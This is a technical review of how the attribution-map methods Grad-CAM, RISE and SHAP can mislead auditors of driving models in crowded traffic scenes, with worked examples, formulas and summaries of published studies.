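# Failure modes of Grad-CAM, RISE and SHAP in dense traffic scenes

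## Driving scenes, attribution maps and the question an audit asks

An attribution map, also called a saliency map, is a heat map over an image that scores each pixel or region by its influence on a model's output. Engineers use these maps to inspect neural networks because nobody can tell from a network's millions of weights why it produced an output. Grad-CAM, RISE and SHAP, which date from 2017 and 2018, are three of the best-known methods for computing them. Much of the work on attribution maps has dealt with image classifiers, which assign one label to a whole image. Images from a car's front camera are harder because they contain many objects at very different distances, several of which look alike and some of which are partly hidden behind others.

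A car with a camera (the "ego vehicle") approaches a city junction behind a lead car, with parked cars along the kerb. Two traffic lights show red. One pedestrian is on the crossing and another stands on the pavement. The driving model brakes, and an auditor wants to know which object made it brake. *Understanding What Vision-Language Models See in Traffic* (Goldshmidt, 2025) describes a similar case, in which a model reports a pedestrian in the crosswalk and advises the car to yield while several other pedestrians are in view. Braking is the right action whichever pedestrian prompted it, so the behaviour alone does not show which one did. A model that brakes for people standing at the kerb would behave correctly here but might fail at a junction where the only pedestrian is already in the road.

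### Which output the map explains

Grad-CAM, RISE and SHAP each explain a single number, which someone has to choose. A classifier gives one score per class, so a map for "car" at the junction would mix the lead car with the parked ones. *ODSmoothGrad* (2023) illustrates this with a photograph of two Labradors. Grad-CAM on a classifier gives one map for the breed, whereas a detector (a model that outputs a box, a class and a confidence for each object it finds) allows a separate map for each dog.

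A detector also produces several outputs for the same object. *ODAM* (2023) computes separate maps for the class score and the box coordinates, and *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) also treats the box's location as needing its own explanation. The pixels that lead the detector to label the crossing figure a "person" may differ from those that determine where the box ends. A segmentation network labels every pixel as road, car, person and so on, so the analyst must decide which pixels' scores to combine before computing an explanation. Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe (2025), in *Reliable Explainability of Deep Learning Spatial-Spectral Classifiers for Improved Semantic Segmentation*, note that saliency methods were proposed primarily for classification and that recent studies have questioned their reliability.

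Vision-language models answer questions about an image in words. Goldshmidt turns the answer into a number by measuring how similar it stays when a mask hides some of the objects. The map therefore depends on how the question is worded. In one street scene, most of the credit went to an approaching car when the model was asked which vehicle the driver should monitor, but moved to a person near the crosswalk when it was asked whether it was safe to proceed.

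For an audit of braking, the natural output to explain is the planned trajectory, which includes both speed and path. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, point out that a slow car ahead on a single-lane road may lower the planned speed without changing the path, while on a multi-lane road the same car may cause a lane change at almost constant speed. In the second case, a map computed for speed would give the car almost no attribution, even though the car changed the plan. Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *What Do They See*, prefer the trajectory to text because a written answer can stay the same while the path shifts enough to matter for safety. They study Alpamayo 1, a vision-language-action model from NVIDIA that produces both text reasoning and a trajectory from camera images.

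A driving model can register a hazard and still fail to avoid it. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) reports that, in matched pairs of simulated scenes, the presence of a hazard could be decoded from a driving model's internal state with a score of 0.998, where 1 is perfect. The model was also run in 24 closed-loop scenes, where its plan moves the car and avoiding a stopped vehicle required braking. It slowed by about 2 metres per second and still hit the vehicle in 13 of them. A map of "is there a hazard?" could correctly highlight the stopped vehicle in all 24 scenes without showing why the car failed to stop.

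### Three ways of computing a map

Gradient-based methods use the network's internals to calculate how strongly the output would respond to a very small change in the values at each location. Grad-CAM does this at an inner layer and combines that layer's feature maps, which are the grids of values that a convolutional network computes over the image.

Masking-based methods hide parts of the image, run the model again and assign importance to the regions that tend to be visible when the output is high. They don't need access to the model's internals. RISE uses many random masks.

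Shapley-based methods use a rule from game theory to divide a team's result among its players. They treat regions of the image as the players and give each region its average added contribution over all orders in which the regions can join. SHAP is a family of methods for computing or approximating these shares. For images, this computation usually also involves hiding regions, so Shapley-based maps have some of the same problems as masking methods.

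### The audit question

The auditor asks whether the output would change if one object were absent and all else stayed the same. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, observe that people who blame a cause implicitly compare the outcome with what would have happened without it. The auditor's question specifies that comparison, so a junction with a parked car is compared with the same junction with an empty stretch of kerb where the car was.

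"Change" also needs a threshold, because a model's output can vary for trivial reasons. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez remove one object at a time from simulated scenes and compare the planner's speed and path before and after. They found that listing the same objects in a different order changed the plan slightly. They therefore count an object as relevant only if removing it changes the speed by more than 2.0 metres per second or the path by more than 1.5 metres on average. These thresholds are the 99th percentiles of the changes that reordering alone produced.

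A pixel map answers this question only indirectly. It scores pixels, but the auditor asked about an object, so someone must combine the scores inside the object's outline into one. A sum favours large objects such as the lead car, while an average favours a traffic light with a few high-scoring pixels. The map also measures the effect of a different change from the one the auditor has in mind. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) describes a gradient as the answer to a counterfactual question about an infinitesimal change, roughly that of nudging one colour value from 232 to 233, whereas the auditor is asking about removing a whole object, such as a pedestrian on a crossing. Masks make large changes, but a mask leaves a patch of other pixels in the image, and random masks rarely follow the outline of one object.

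Even with clean inputs, sharing credit and testing absence are different operations, so their results can differ without any miscalculation. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. The inputs are 1 and 3, zero stands for absence, and the output is 1. Their method, Integrated Gradients, assigns all of the output to the input with the value 1, while the Shapley rule assigns half to each input. Setting either input to zero reduces the output to zero, so on the absence test each input accounts for the full output.

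Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general version of this difficulty for methods that are complete (the scores add up to the difference between the output and a baseline output) and linear (if features do not interact, each gets the score it would get alone). SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. For moderately rich classes of models, including ordinary neural networks, a user of such scores cannot be sure of doing better than random guessing about how the model responds when a feature changes within a set range around its present value. A score of zero does not imply that the feature has no effect. This is a worst-case result, so it does not show that SHAP maps of road scenes are usually wrong. But an auditor who concludes that a region had no influence because it is cold on the map relies on an assumption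 about the model that the map cannot provide. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest defining the task concretely and then querying the model repeatedly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) draws a similar lesson from its survey of failure modes, which it traces to using methods for questions they were not designed to answer.

### Faithful maps and plausible maps

If the map for the braking decision highlights the crossing pedestrian, most people would find it satisfying, but the model may not have relied on the pedestrian. An explanation is plausible if it satisfies people and faithful if it matches what the model actually used, a distinction that *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) credits to Jacovi and Goldberg. For images, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) gives a workable definition: a faithful map identifies all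 the regions that substantially influence the output, and no others.

Mucsányi and colleagues describe checking explanations against human expectation as confirmation bias. They extend the criticism to a common numerical test, which measures how well a map overlaps the box that people drew around the object. If a model relied on the background, the map with the worse overlap could be the better explanation. *GLIMPSE* (2025) gives an example from a sports image that the model answered correctly. People looked at the players, while the map highlighted the court's surface and its lines, which are good evidence.

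The distinction between plausibility and faithfulness affects how to read some of the driving results. Goldshmidt had three annotators pick an object in each traffic scene and write a question that required attention to it, then counted how often the top-scoring object was the one they had picked. With GPT-4o and the best masking strategy, this happened in 63.8% of cases. The figure measures plausibility, and it measures faithfulness only to the extent that the model used the object the annotators chose. Plausibility and faithfulness can vary independently. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) examined models trained with guidance on what their explanations should highlight and found, with six attribution methods including SHAP, that more plausible maps did not imply less reliance on a planted shortcut.

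### A biased model or a faulty map

Now suppose that the map lights up the parked cars. There are two quite different ways in which this could come about.

The model may be biased. Perhaps cars drove slowly on streets lined with parked cars in its training data, and it learned to slow down for the parked cars themselves. If so, the map is right and the problem is in the model. Mucsányi and colleagues give a comparable example from classification, in which a network recognises cars partly by the highway behind them.

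Or the map may contain an artefact. Perhaps the pedestrian stepped out from between two parked cars, and the masks that hid a car also hid the pedestrian's legs. The braking score fell because the legs were hidden, but the method attributed the drop to the car. In that case the model is fine, and the auditor would be wrong to retrain it.

We cannot tell these cases apart just by looking at the map, and Mucsányi and colleagues say the same of unintuitive explanations in general. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote in 2017 that every empirical test they could think of failed to separate faults in the model from faults in the attribution method and side effects of altering the image. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), a survey of AI safety methods, repeats the point for gradient-based maps. The audit question does separate the cases, at least in principle. If we remove the parked car and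 leave the pedestrian intact, only a biased model will plan a different speed.

Panda and colleagues say only that pixel-level explanations "may conflate object importance with artifacts introduced by position, masking, or occlusion". The three papers they cite for this appear from their titles to be about the salience of road signs and traffic lights, not the testing of attribution maps. The claim is therefore best treated as a hypothesis about three confounds, each of which needs a definition.

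- **Position.** An object's score depends on where the object lies in the frame in a way that the model's output does not. The second half of the definition is essential, since a good driving model should respond more to a person in its lane than to one on the pavement.
- **Masking.** The output changes because of the fill, the black, grey or blurred patch that replaces the hidden pixels, and not because the object has gone. Sundararajan and colleagues warned that scores may drop simply because the network never met such an image in training.
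- **Occlusion.** Objects overlap in the image, so that a change to one of them alters how much of another is visible, and the score of one object picks up the influence of its neighbour. (Occlusion is also the name of an early masking method that slides a square across the image. The confound concerns objects that hide one another.)

A single grey rectangle over the lead car can bring in all three at once.

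### Why traffic scenes are hard

Several features of road scenes make these confounds more likely to matter. One is the number of similar objects. Panda and colleagues took the most crowded front-camera frame from each of 210 drives in nuScenes, a public collection recorded in Boston and Singapore. The frames held between 6 and 32 detected objects, and their totals average seven or eight cars, about three people and two or three traffic lights per frame. With that many cars in view, saying that the model looked at a car explains little, because it doesn't identify which one.

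Overlap grows with the number of objects. Goldshmidt notes that rectangular masks may cover the neighbours of the object they should hide. Even with masks designed to avoid covering its neighbours, the results got worse in scenes with more than 15 objects.

Redundant cues cause a different problem, one that affects the audit question itself. At the junction, the crossing pedestrian and each of the two red lights are all sufficient reasons to stop, a combination that Panda and colleagues also mention. If a model brakes whenever at least one of the three is present, deleting any one of them changes nothing, so the answer to the audit question is "no" for each, although together they are the whole reason for braking. A Shapley-based score would do better, giving each a third of the credit. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez show the opposite case, in which two slow cars block both lanes and both count as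 relevant on the removal test. An audit of a crowded scene therefore has to test groups of objects as well as single ones.

Their results also suggest that a method can find a much smaller share of the relevant objects when a scene has more than one. They tested attention weights, the internal values a Transformer network uses to mix information from its inputs, at the setting that found the most relevant objects. On straight multi-lane roads, the weights identified 90.5% of the relevant objects when a scene had one and 48.6% when it had two. These figures do not transfer to Grad-CAM, RISE and SHAP, which are different tools, but those methods would have to work in the same scenes.

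A distant traffic light may determine whether the car stops while covering only a tiny part of the frame. Alpamayo 1 represents each camera image by only 180 tokens, or units of information, in its language-model component, so a distant light is likely to share a token with whatever surrounds it. An attribution map computed on a similarly coarse grid cannot show the light's outline, and the highlighted patch around it may also cover a signpost, a tree and the roof of a parked van.

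## Grad-CAM: one weight per channel and a coarse grid

Grad-CAM (Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping) computes a heat map from one inner layer of a convolutional network. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced it in *Grad-CAM*, a 2016 preprint followed by a conference version in 2017. It extends Class Activation Mapping (CAM), an older method that works only for networks of one particular design. Grad-CAM needs one pass through the network and part of a pass back, so it takes much less computation than methods that run the network repeatedly on altered images.

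In a traffic scene, Grad-CAM can highlight the wrong object for two reasons. It gives each channel one weight for the whole image, although the network's output may depend on the channel's response to one object but not on its response to another. It also works on a coarse grid, where a distant pedestrian may occupy less than one cell.

### The computation

Each channel of a convolutional layer produces a feature map, whose values are high wherever the channel's pattern occurs. One channel might respond to upright figures and another to wheels. Grad-CAM usually uses the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. Selvaraju and colleagues chose this layer because deeper layers capture more of what an object is, but the fully connected layers that follow lose its location.

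1. Choose the score $y$ to explain, for example a braking score. It can be any output that has a gradient. For a classifier it is the class score before the network converts its scores into probabilities.
2. Compute the gradient of $y$ with respect to every value in the layer. The gradient at cell $(i,j)$ of feature map $A^k$ gives the rate at which $y$ would rise if that value rose slightly.
3. Average the gradients over all $Z$ cells of each feature map. The average is the weight of that channel:

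$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

4. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add the maps together and set negative totals to zero:

$$L_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

5. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image, usually with bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring cells smoothly. Then rescale the values to run from 0 to 1 for display.

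Selvaraju and colleagues set negative values in the map to zero because they wanted only the features that raise the score. Without this step, their maps sometimes highlighted more than the chosen class. In driving, it means that the sign of the output affects which features the map shows. A pedestrian on the crossing lowers the planned speed, so on a map of planned speed the pedestrian's cells would tend to be negative and disappear. To show the pedestrian, the auditor has to map the reduction in speed instead, but that map will leave out a green light that counted against braking.

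Rescaling removes the heatmap's magnitude by setting the strongest cell to 1, whether the output depends on that cell heavily or hardly at all. Even a frame with little evidence for slowing down will therefore have a hot spot.

Redundant cues make this worse. Suppose the pedestrian or either red light alone can raise the braking score to its maximum. A slight change to any one of them then doesn't change the score, so all the gradients are zero and the map is blank. In a real network the gradients would rarely be exactly zero, and rescaling would magnify the small values that remained.

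### One weight for two objects

In a simplified example, a channel has two cells, one containing the pedestrian on the crossing and the other a parked car. The channel has the value 1 in both. The later layers use only the value in the pedestrian's cell, so the gradient is, say, 4 there and 0 in the car's cell. Grad-CAM averages the gradients to get a weight of 2 and multiplies both values by it. The pedestrian and the car therefore each score 2, although the car had no effect on the output.

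A larger grid would not help. On a grid of 196 cells where the gradient is zero except at the pedestrian, the weight falls to 4/196, or about 0.02, but it falls equally for both objects, and rescaling brings both back to 1.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, trace the error to the averaging step and leave it out. Their method, HiResCAM, multiplies each value by its own gradient and only then adds up the channels:

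$$H_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\,A^k_{ij}$$

In the example, this gives 4 for the pedestrian and 0 for the car. The table adds two cases where the car's response lowers the braking score. All scores are from before Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero.

| Gradient at pedestrian / car | Average weight | Grad-CAM score, pedestrian / car | HiResCAM score, pedestrian / car |
|---|---|---|---|
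| 4 / 0 | 2 | 2 / 2 | 4 / 0 |
| 4 / −2 | 1 | 1 / 1 | 4 / −2 |
| 4 / −4 | 0 | 0 / 0 | 4 / −4 |

In the second row, Grad-CAM presents the car as a reason to brake when it was a reason not to. In the third, the gradients cancel and both objects vanish from the map. Draelos and Carin explain that a channel's contribution to a Grad-CAM map either keeps the pattern of the feature map or reverses all of it, never just one part. The example shows that this error can happen, but not that it is common. A real layer has hundreds of channels, and a channel that responded only to pedestrians would restore some of the difference between the two objects.

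Whether averaging the gradients loses information depends on the layers after the feature maps. Many classifiers, including the ResNet and DenseNet families, average each feature map into one number and apply a single linear layer to the results. Every cell of a channel then has the same gradient, so averaging loses nothing. Draelos and Carin prove that for these networks CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give identical maps at the last convolutional layer.

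Good results for Grad-CAM on such classifiers may therefore not carry over to a driving model. A planner should respond strongly to a person in its lane and weakly to the same person on the pavement. If one channel responds to people in both places, its gradients must differ between the two, which makes their average misleading. The problem would be smaller if the network had learned a separate channel for people in the lane.

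Each cell of a HiResCAM map is guaranteed to equal that cell's contribution to the score when the last convolutional layer feeds a single fully connected layer. The score is then a weighted sum of the feature-map values plus a constant, and the gradients are the weights. Draelos and Carin state that neither HiResCAM nor Grad-CAM has such a proof for networks with several layers after the last convolution, which probably include most driving planners.

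They also compared the two methods on PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection of everyday photographs, using two networks that satisfy the condition. Grad-CAM's maps differed from the true contributions for all 20 classes. HiResCAM's error was zero only because its own map served as the reference, so this comparison illustrates the proof more than it independently tests it.

Crowd workers saw both the Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps for 250 pairs of image and class. For the class "person", 65% of their answers judged the Grad-CAM map to be more focused on the person, against 22% for HiResCAM. Grad-CAM's maps also matched the outlines of objects slightly better, with a mean overlap of 31.8% against 29.1% on one of the networks, although they are less faithful than HiResCAM's. Like Mucsányi and colleagues, Draelos and Carin reject overlap as a test of an explanation.

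In a medical example of this harm, Grad-CAM maps of chest scans gave the impression that a network was using the heart and body wall to detect lung abnormalities. HiResCAM, applied to the same network and scan, highlighted the lungs. An auditor who relied on the Grad-CAM map might have tried to repair a network that was already using the right region.

### Scores in a strip the network cannot use

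A more direct test is to build a network that cannot use part of the image and see whether Grad-CAM still highlights that part. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau did this in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (2024), first in theory and then with a trained network.

Their theorem concerns a small network with one convolutional layer, a pooling step and one linear layer. They set to zero all the weights that connect the linear layer to the lower half of the feature maps, so that this half cannot affect the output. The filters and the remaining weights are random draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\tau$, as in a network before training. If the number of filters $V$ is greater than 20, the expected Grad-CAM score of a cell satisfies

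$$\mathbb{E}[L_{ij}] \;\ge\; \frac{V-20}{\sqrt{V}}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\,\lVert m\rVert$$

Here $h \times w$ is the size of the feature map, $h' \times w'$ is its size after pooling, and $\lVert m\rVert$ measures the brightness of the image patch under the cell. The bound is the same in both halves of the image. Any patch that is not completely black has a positive expected score, even in the half the network cannot use.

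This result is weaker than it may seem, because Grad-CAM sets negative scores to zero, so the average is positive as long as the score is sometimes above zero. With random weights, the sum before this step is as likely to be positive as negative. Taimeskhanov and colleagues say the theory's main limitation is that it covers only untrained networks, although they point to research in which some networks stay close to their starting weights during training.

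The experiment used a modified version of VGG16, an image classifier. In this version, the last feature maps have 14 rows and 14 columns, and the weights connecting the bottom nine rows to the next layer were held at zero throughout training. Cells near the edge of this region share some image content with cells that the network does use, so only the bottom 54 pixels, 24% of the image, cannot influence the output. The network still classified images reasonably well. The correct label was among its top five guesses for 87.0% of validation images, compared with 90.4% for the same network without the restriction.

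They then made two sets of 100 test images, each showing two animals of the same kind, one in the visible part and one in the strip. For STACK-MIX they joined the upper part of one photograph to the lower part of another. For STACK-GEN they used an image generator to put one animal on top of another, which looks less artificial. The table gives the size of the map inside the strip as a percentage of the whole map's size, and a correct map would score 0.

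| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 ± 10.3 | 18.5 ± 10.6 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 ± 9.9 | 20.8 ± 9.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 ± 13.4 | 21.6 ± 11.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 ± 9.0 | 22.8 ± 9.0 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 ± 8.1 | 28.5 ± 7.9 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 ± 7.9 | 32.0 ± 7.8 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 ± 19.7 | 55.8 ± 21.6 |

In these figures, "size" means the square root of the sum of squared scores, so Grad-CAM's 22.7 means that the strip held about 5% of the total squared score, not 22.7% of the heat. A flat map would score 49, so Grad-CAM did favour the visible part. Eigen-CAM did worse than a flat map.

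Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM do not use gradients. Score-CAM sets a channel's weight by masking the image with that channel's feature map and running the network again. Ablation-CAM switches the channel off and measures the drop in the score. Both still highlighted the strip, which suggests that the fault comes from using one weight for a whole channel, however one computes it. Enlarging the map to image size cannot explain the result either, since the cells over the strip are several rows away from the nearest row the network uses.

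HiResCAM avoids the error because the gradients in the blocked rows are zero, but it also leaves out regions that can affect the output. Its map is blank over the bottom 61% of the image, although only 24% has no influence. The band in between can still affect the output through cells higher up. An auditor therefore can't conclude from a cold region on a HiResCAM map that the objects in it had no effect.

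The study has other limits. Its networks are classifiers, and the wall is an extreme case in which later layers use one part of a feature map and ignore another. In a driving model, later layers would usually use both parts, but to different degrees. The animal in the strip also belongs to the same class as the visible one, so the same channels probably respond to both. Traffic scenes also often contain several objects of the same class, such as cars.

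### Cells larger than a pedestrian

The second weakness is the coarse grid. A layer's stride is the number of image pixels between one cell and the next. With a stride of 32, a frame of 1600 by 900 pixels becomes a grid of about 50 by 28 cells, each covering 32 by 32 pixels. A distant pedestrian 12 pixels wide and 36 pixels tall has less than half the area of one cell. A cell that contains part of the pedestrian might also contain the kerb and the rear of a parked van, and all three share one score.

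Enlarging the heatmap to the size of the image hides how coarse the grid is. Bilinear interpolation turns a single hot cell into a smooth patch up to 64 pixels wide, more than five times the width of the pedestrian. The pattern inside the patch comes only from the interpolation, although it looks like a measurement made at every pixel. If the auditor adds up the heat within each object's outline, some of it is counted toward the van only because the van is next to the pedestrian.

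HiResCAM uses the same grid, so it cannot separate two objects in one cell either. Each cell also depends on more than the 32 by 32 pixels beneath it, because each convolution mixes in information from neighbouring cells. After many layers, a value may reflect a large part of the frame. The padding that networks add at the edges of an image also leaves traces in the feature maps, which can make the heatmap depend on an object's position.

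One remedy is to use an earlier layer, where a stride of 8 gives a grid of about 200 by 112 cells for the same frame. But Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM became significantly worse at separating classes as they moved from deep to shallow layers of a ResNet. *Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations*, by Qiu, Jin and Zhang, attributes the restriction to coarse, deep layers to the use of one global weight per channel. If so, the two weaknesses have the same cause. A plausible reason is that early channels respond to simple patterns such as edges, which occur all over a street scene, so a single weight for all of them does little to distinguish one object from another.

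Selvaraju and colleagues offered a different remedy, Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the coarse map by a second map that traces fine detail. The resulting map is sharper, but this doesn't show that it is more faithful. Draelos and Carin cite a test in which Guided Grad-CAM's maps still looked convincing after the network's weights had been replaced with random ones. Plain Grad-CAM passed that test. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review, finds that no weighting rule yet works with any model while also guaranteeing faithfulness, high resolution and low computing requirements.

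### Several objects of one class

An auditor can use Grad-CAM to explain a single detection, such as a detector's confidence that the third figure from the left is a person, but the map still tends to highlight everybody in the frame. The gradients for this detection are concentrated around the third figure, but averaging them into one weight per channel discards their location. Channels that respond to people receive a high weight, which applies wherever those channels are active.

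*ODAM* keeps each gradient at its own position in the feature map. It smooths the gradients slightly, with a filter whose width depends on the size of the detected object, and multiplies them with the feature map cell by cell. The smoothing reduces noise. Otherwise, the calculation is the same as HiResCAM's. One map takes about 2 milliseconds.

*ODAM* compares methods by how much heat leaks to other objects, measured as the share of all heat inside object boxes that falls in boxes other than the target's. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, the leak was 77.0% for Grad-CAM and 34.8% for ODAM. On CrowdHuman, which averages 22.6 people per image, the figures were 91.4% and 56.9%. A map that divided its heat equally among 22.6 people would put about 96% on the wrong ones, so in a crowd Grad-CAM hardly distinguishes the target from anyone else. In a user study, participants who used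 the maps to tell apart people in these crowds were right 14.2% of the time with Grad-CAM and 94.0% with ODAM.

Even ODAM put more than half of its heat in other people's boxes on CrowdHuman. Some of this comes from measuring with boxes, which overlap when people stand close together. On COCO, replacing boxes with exact outlines reduced ODAM's leak from 34.8% to 19.5%, while Grad-CAM's fell only from 77.0% to 72.7%.

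The measure also assumes that a detector should use only the target object. A detector might recognise a half-hidden pedestrian partly from the car in front, and a faithful map would then include the car. *ODAM* acknowledges this conflict and describes an extra training procedure that separates the maps of different objects. The procedure reduced the leak on CrowdHuman to 51.3% but made the maps slightly less faithful on tests that delete or insert pixels. Because it changes the detector, it cannot help an auditor who has to examine a finished model.

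*Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM++* (Yamauchi, 2024) addresses the same problem by improving an earlier method for single detections. That method still averaged the gradients and could highlight only part of the important region.

These methods explain why a detector reported a particular pedestrian. The audit of the braking decision, however, has to explain the planner's output, which is usually one trajectory for the whole scene, with no separate output for each pedestrian. An engineer could also apply cell-by-cell weights to the trajectory, but there would be no detected object to set the width of the smoothing filter, and no proof that the scores match how the planner used each location.

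### Transformers and current driving models

Many recent driving models process images with transformers, for which Grad-CAM was not designed. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and represents each patch as a token, a list of numbers. To apply Grad-CAM, an engineer has to arrange the tokens back into a grid and treat each position in their lists as a channel. Attention mixes information between tokens in every layer, so after many layers the token at the parked car's location may contain information about the pedestrian.

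The engineer must also decide which internal values to use, from which layer, and which gradients to average. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that these choices yield well over 100 plausible Grad-CAM maps for one standard model and one image. Some maps highlighted the object, while others looked almost inverted. Maps from the last layer could be nearly blank, because the classifier takes its answer from a single summary token, so the patch tokens there have little or no gradient. The same would happen in a driving model that computed its trajectory only from non-image tokens.

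Few papers explain which version they used. Wall and colleagues examined 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a closely related method to vision transformers, and 58% cited only methods designed for convolutional networks. Only 15% justified their adaptation or cited work that explicitly made one. So a heat map labelled "Grad-CAM" in a transformer paper may be one of many the researchers could have shown, and readers often cannot tell how they chose it.

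In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) tested 13 attribution methods on eight image classifiers, using 1,000 photographs. They counted how often the hottest point of a map fell inside the box around the labelled object. Grad-CAM's rate was 0.98 on a ResNet and 0.93 on a standard vision transformer. On a model that uses linear attention, a variant that needs less computation, the rate was 0.55, below the 0.61 that a random point would achieve. The methods' ranking on one classifier poorly predicted their ranking on another, with an average correlation of 0.35.

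The high scores were easy to reach because the objects were large and mostly central, so nearly any compact map would hit the box. When Nishankar and colleagues measured the share of heat inside the exact outline of the object, Grad-CAM's scores fell to 0.58 on the ResNet and 0.56 on the vision transformer. Its maps were also less stable on the vision transformer, where they varied about seven times as much as on the ResNet under very small changes to the image. Both location tests measure plausibility, meaning agreement with the labelled object. Because each photograph had one main object, they do not test whether Grad-CAM can separate two.

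Tests that remove parts of the image come closer to measuring faithfulness, and their results are mixed. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) deleted regions of industrial inspection images in the order given by each map. Lower scores are better in this test. On a small vision transformer, Grad-CAM scored 0.492, no better than a random order (0.480), while attention rollout, which follows the attention weights from layer to layer, scored 0.221. But Grad-CAM did about as badly on the study's convolutional networks (0.495 to 0.525), so the transformer may not be the cause of its poor score.

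Attention rollout did much worse when images contained more than one class of object. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) tested several transformer explanation methods on photographs with two classes, using a removal score where higher is better. Rollout scored 0.15 on one collection, while two methods in the CAM family scored 0.43 and 0.46. Those two were redesigned for transformers, so their results are not evidence for plain Grad-CAM. But they suggest that a ranking of methods on single-subject images may not hold for a crowded junction.

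Most of this evidence concerns classifiers. Driving research has also moved towards transformers, as in *Explainable Multi-Camera 3D Object Detection with Transformer-Based Saliency Maps* (2023), but work on explaining planned trajectories is at an earlier stage. *TuringPAI* (2026) presents a vision-language-action model for driving and notes that evaluations of such models have used attribution maps less. It uses Integrated Gradients instead of Grad-CAM to compute attribution maps for the planned trajectory across seven camera views.

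In one example from *TuringPAI*, the map for one version of the model shows stronger attribution around a pedestrian or cyclist at the front left than the map for another version. The paper calls the difference qualitative and says only that it may indicate an additional visual cue. One way to check would be to remove that road user from the scene and compare the model's trajectories with and without them. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) objects more broadly that saliency maps show only the most prominent influence on a driving decision, when there are usually several. At the junction, a map that highlighted the pedestrian could leave the auditor unaware that the model had also responded to the red lights.

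## RISE: scores from random masks

RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) computes a heat map by running a model thousands of times on copies of one image, each with different random parts blacked out. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced it in *RISE* (2018) and applied it to image classifiers. RISE needs only the model's output, so it doesn't use Grad-CAM's channel weights and works on a transformer or a driving planner as well as a convolutional network.

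One of the paper's first examples is a photograph of several sheep to which a classifier also assigned the label "cow". The map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep, so RISE can separate similar objects when the output depends on only one of them. This is harder in a street scene, because the random masks are coarse and the objects are small, numerous and of very different sizes.

### From masks to a map

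1. Choose the output $f$ to explain, for example a braking score between 0 and 1.
2. Draw a small grid and make each cell visible (1) with probability $p$, otherwise hidden (0).
3. Enlarge the grid to slightly more than the size of the image, with bilinear interpolation, so that the cells have soft edges. Then cut out a piece the size of the image, at a random offset of up to one cell.
4. Multiply the image by this mask, which turns the hidden areas black (a choice with its own effect on the output), and run the model.
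5. Repeat with $N$ masks, average the masks weighted by the model's outputs, and divide by $p$:

$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{pN}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I\odot M_i)\,M_i(\lambda)$$

Here $I$ is the image, $M_i(\lambda)$ is the value of mask $i$ at pixel $\lambda$, and $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The score estimates the expected output given that the pixel is visible, $\mathbb{E}[f \mid M(\lambda)=1]$. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that this interpretation is exact only if we ignore the masks' soft edges, where pixels are partly visible.

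Petsiuk and colleagues give two reasons for starting from a small grid. Switching pixels independently can make the output swing for no meaningful reason, and it allows far too many masks. A 224 by 224 pixel image has $2^{50{,}176}$ possible masks, compared with $2^{49}$ for a 7 by 7 grid. They used these sizes, so each cell was 32 pixels wide. Half the cells were visible on average, and they ran 4,000 masks for the network VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50.

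Similar settings are still in use. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* used 4,000 masks on an 8 by 8 grid as a control that does not favour any one network design.

### Why irrelevant road scores 0.5

Suppose that half the cells are visible on average and that the model outputs 1 (brake) if a particular pedestrian is visible and 0 otherwise. Every mask that shows the pedestrian gives an output of 1, so the pedestrian's pixels score 1. Half of the masks that show a patch of road far from the pedestrian also show the pedestrian, so the road scores 0.5 even though it doesn't affect the output.

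This offset varies with the image and the output. *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models* (Hatakeyama, Sakuma and colleagues, 2020) shows one RISE map with values from 0.016 to 0.023 and another with values from 0.375 to 0.550, so no single threshold could separate relevant from irrelevant pixels in both.

The offset distorts results most when an auditor adds up pixel scores to get an object score. The distant pedestrian covers 12 by 36 pixels, so its score totals 432 if every pixel is at 1. A lead car that the model ignores covers 300 by 250 pixels, so its score totals 37,500 if every pixel is at 0.5. Averaging instead of adding helps, but the car still appears half as important as the pedestrian.

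Hatakeyama and colleagues remove the offset by subtracting the average output over the masks that hide the pixel:

$$D(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}[f \mid M(\lambda)=1] - \mathbb{E}[f \mid M(\lambda)=0]$$

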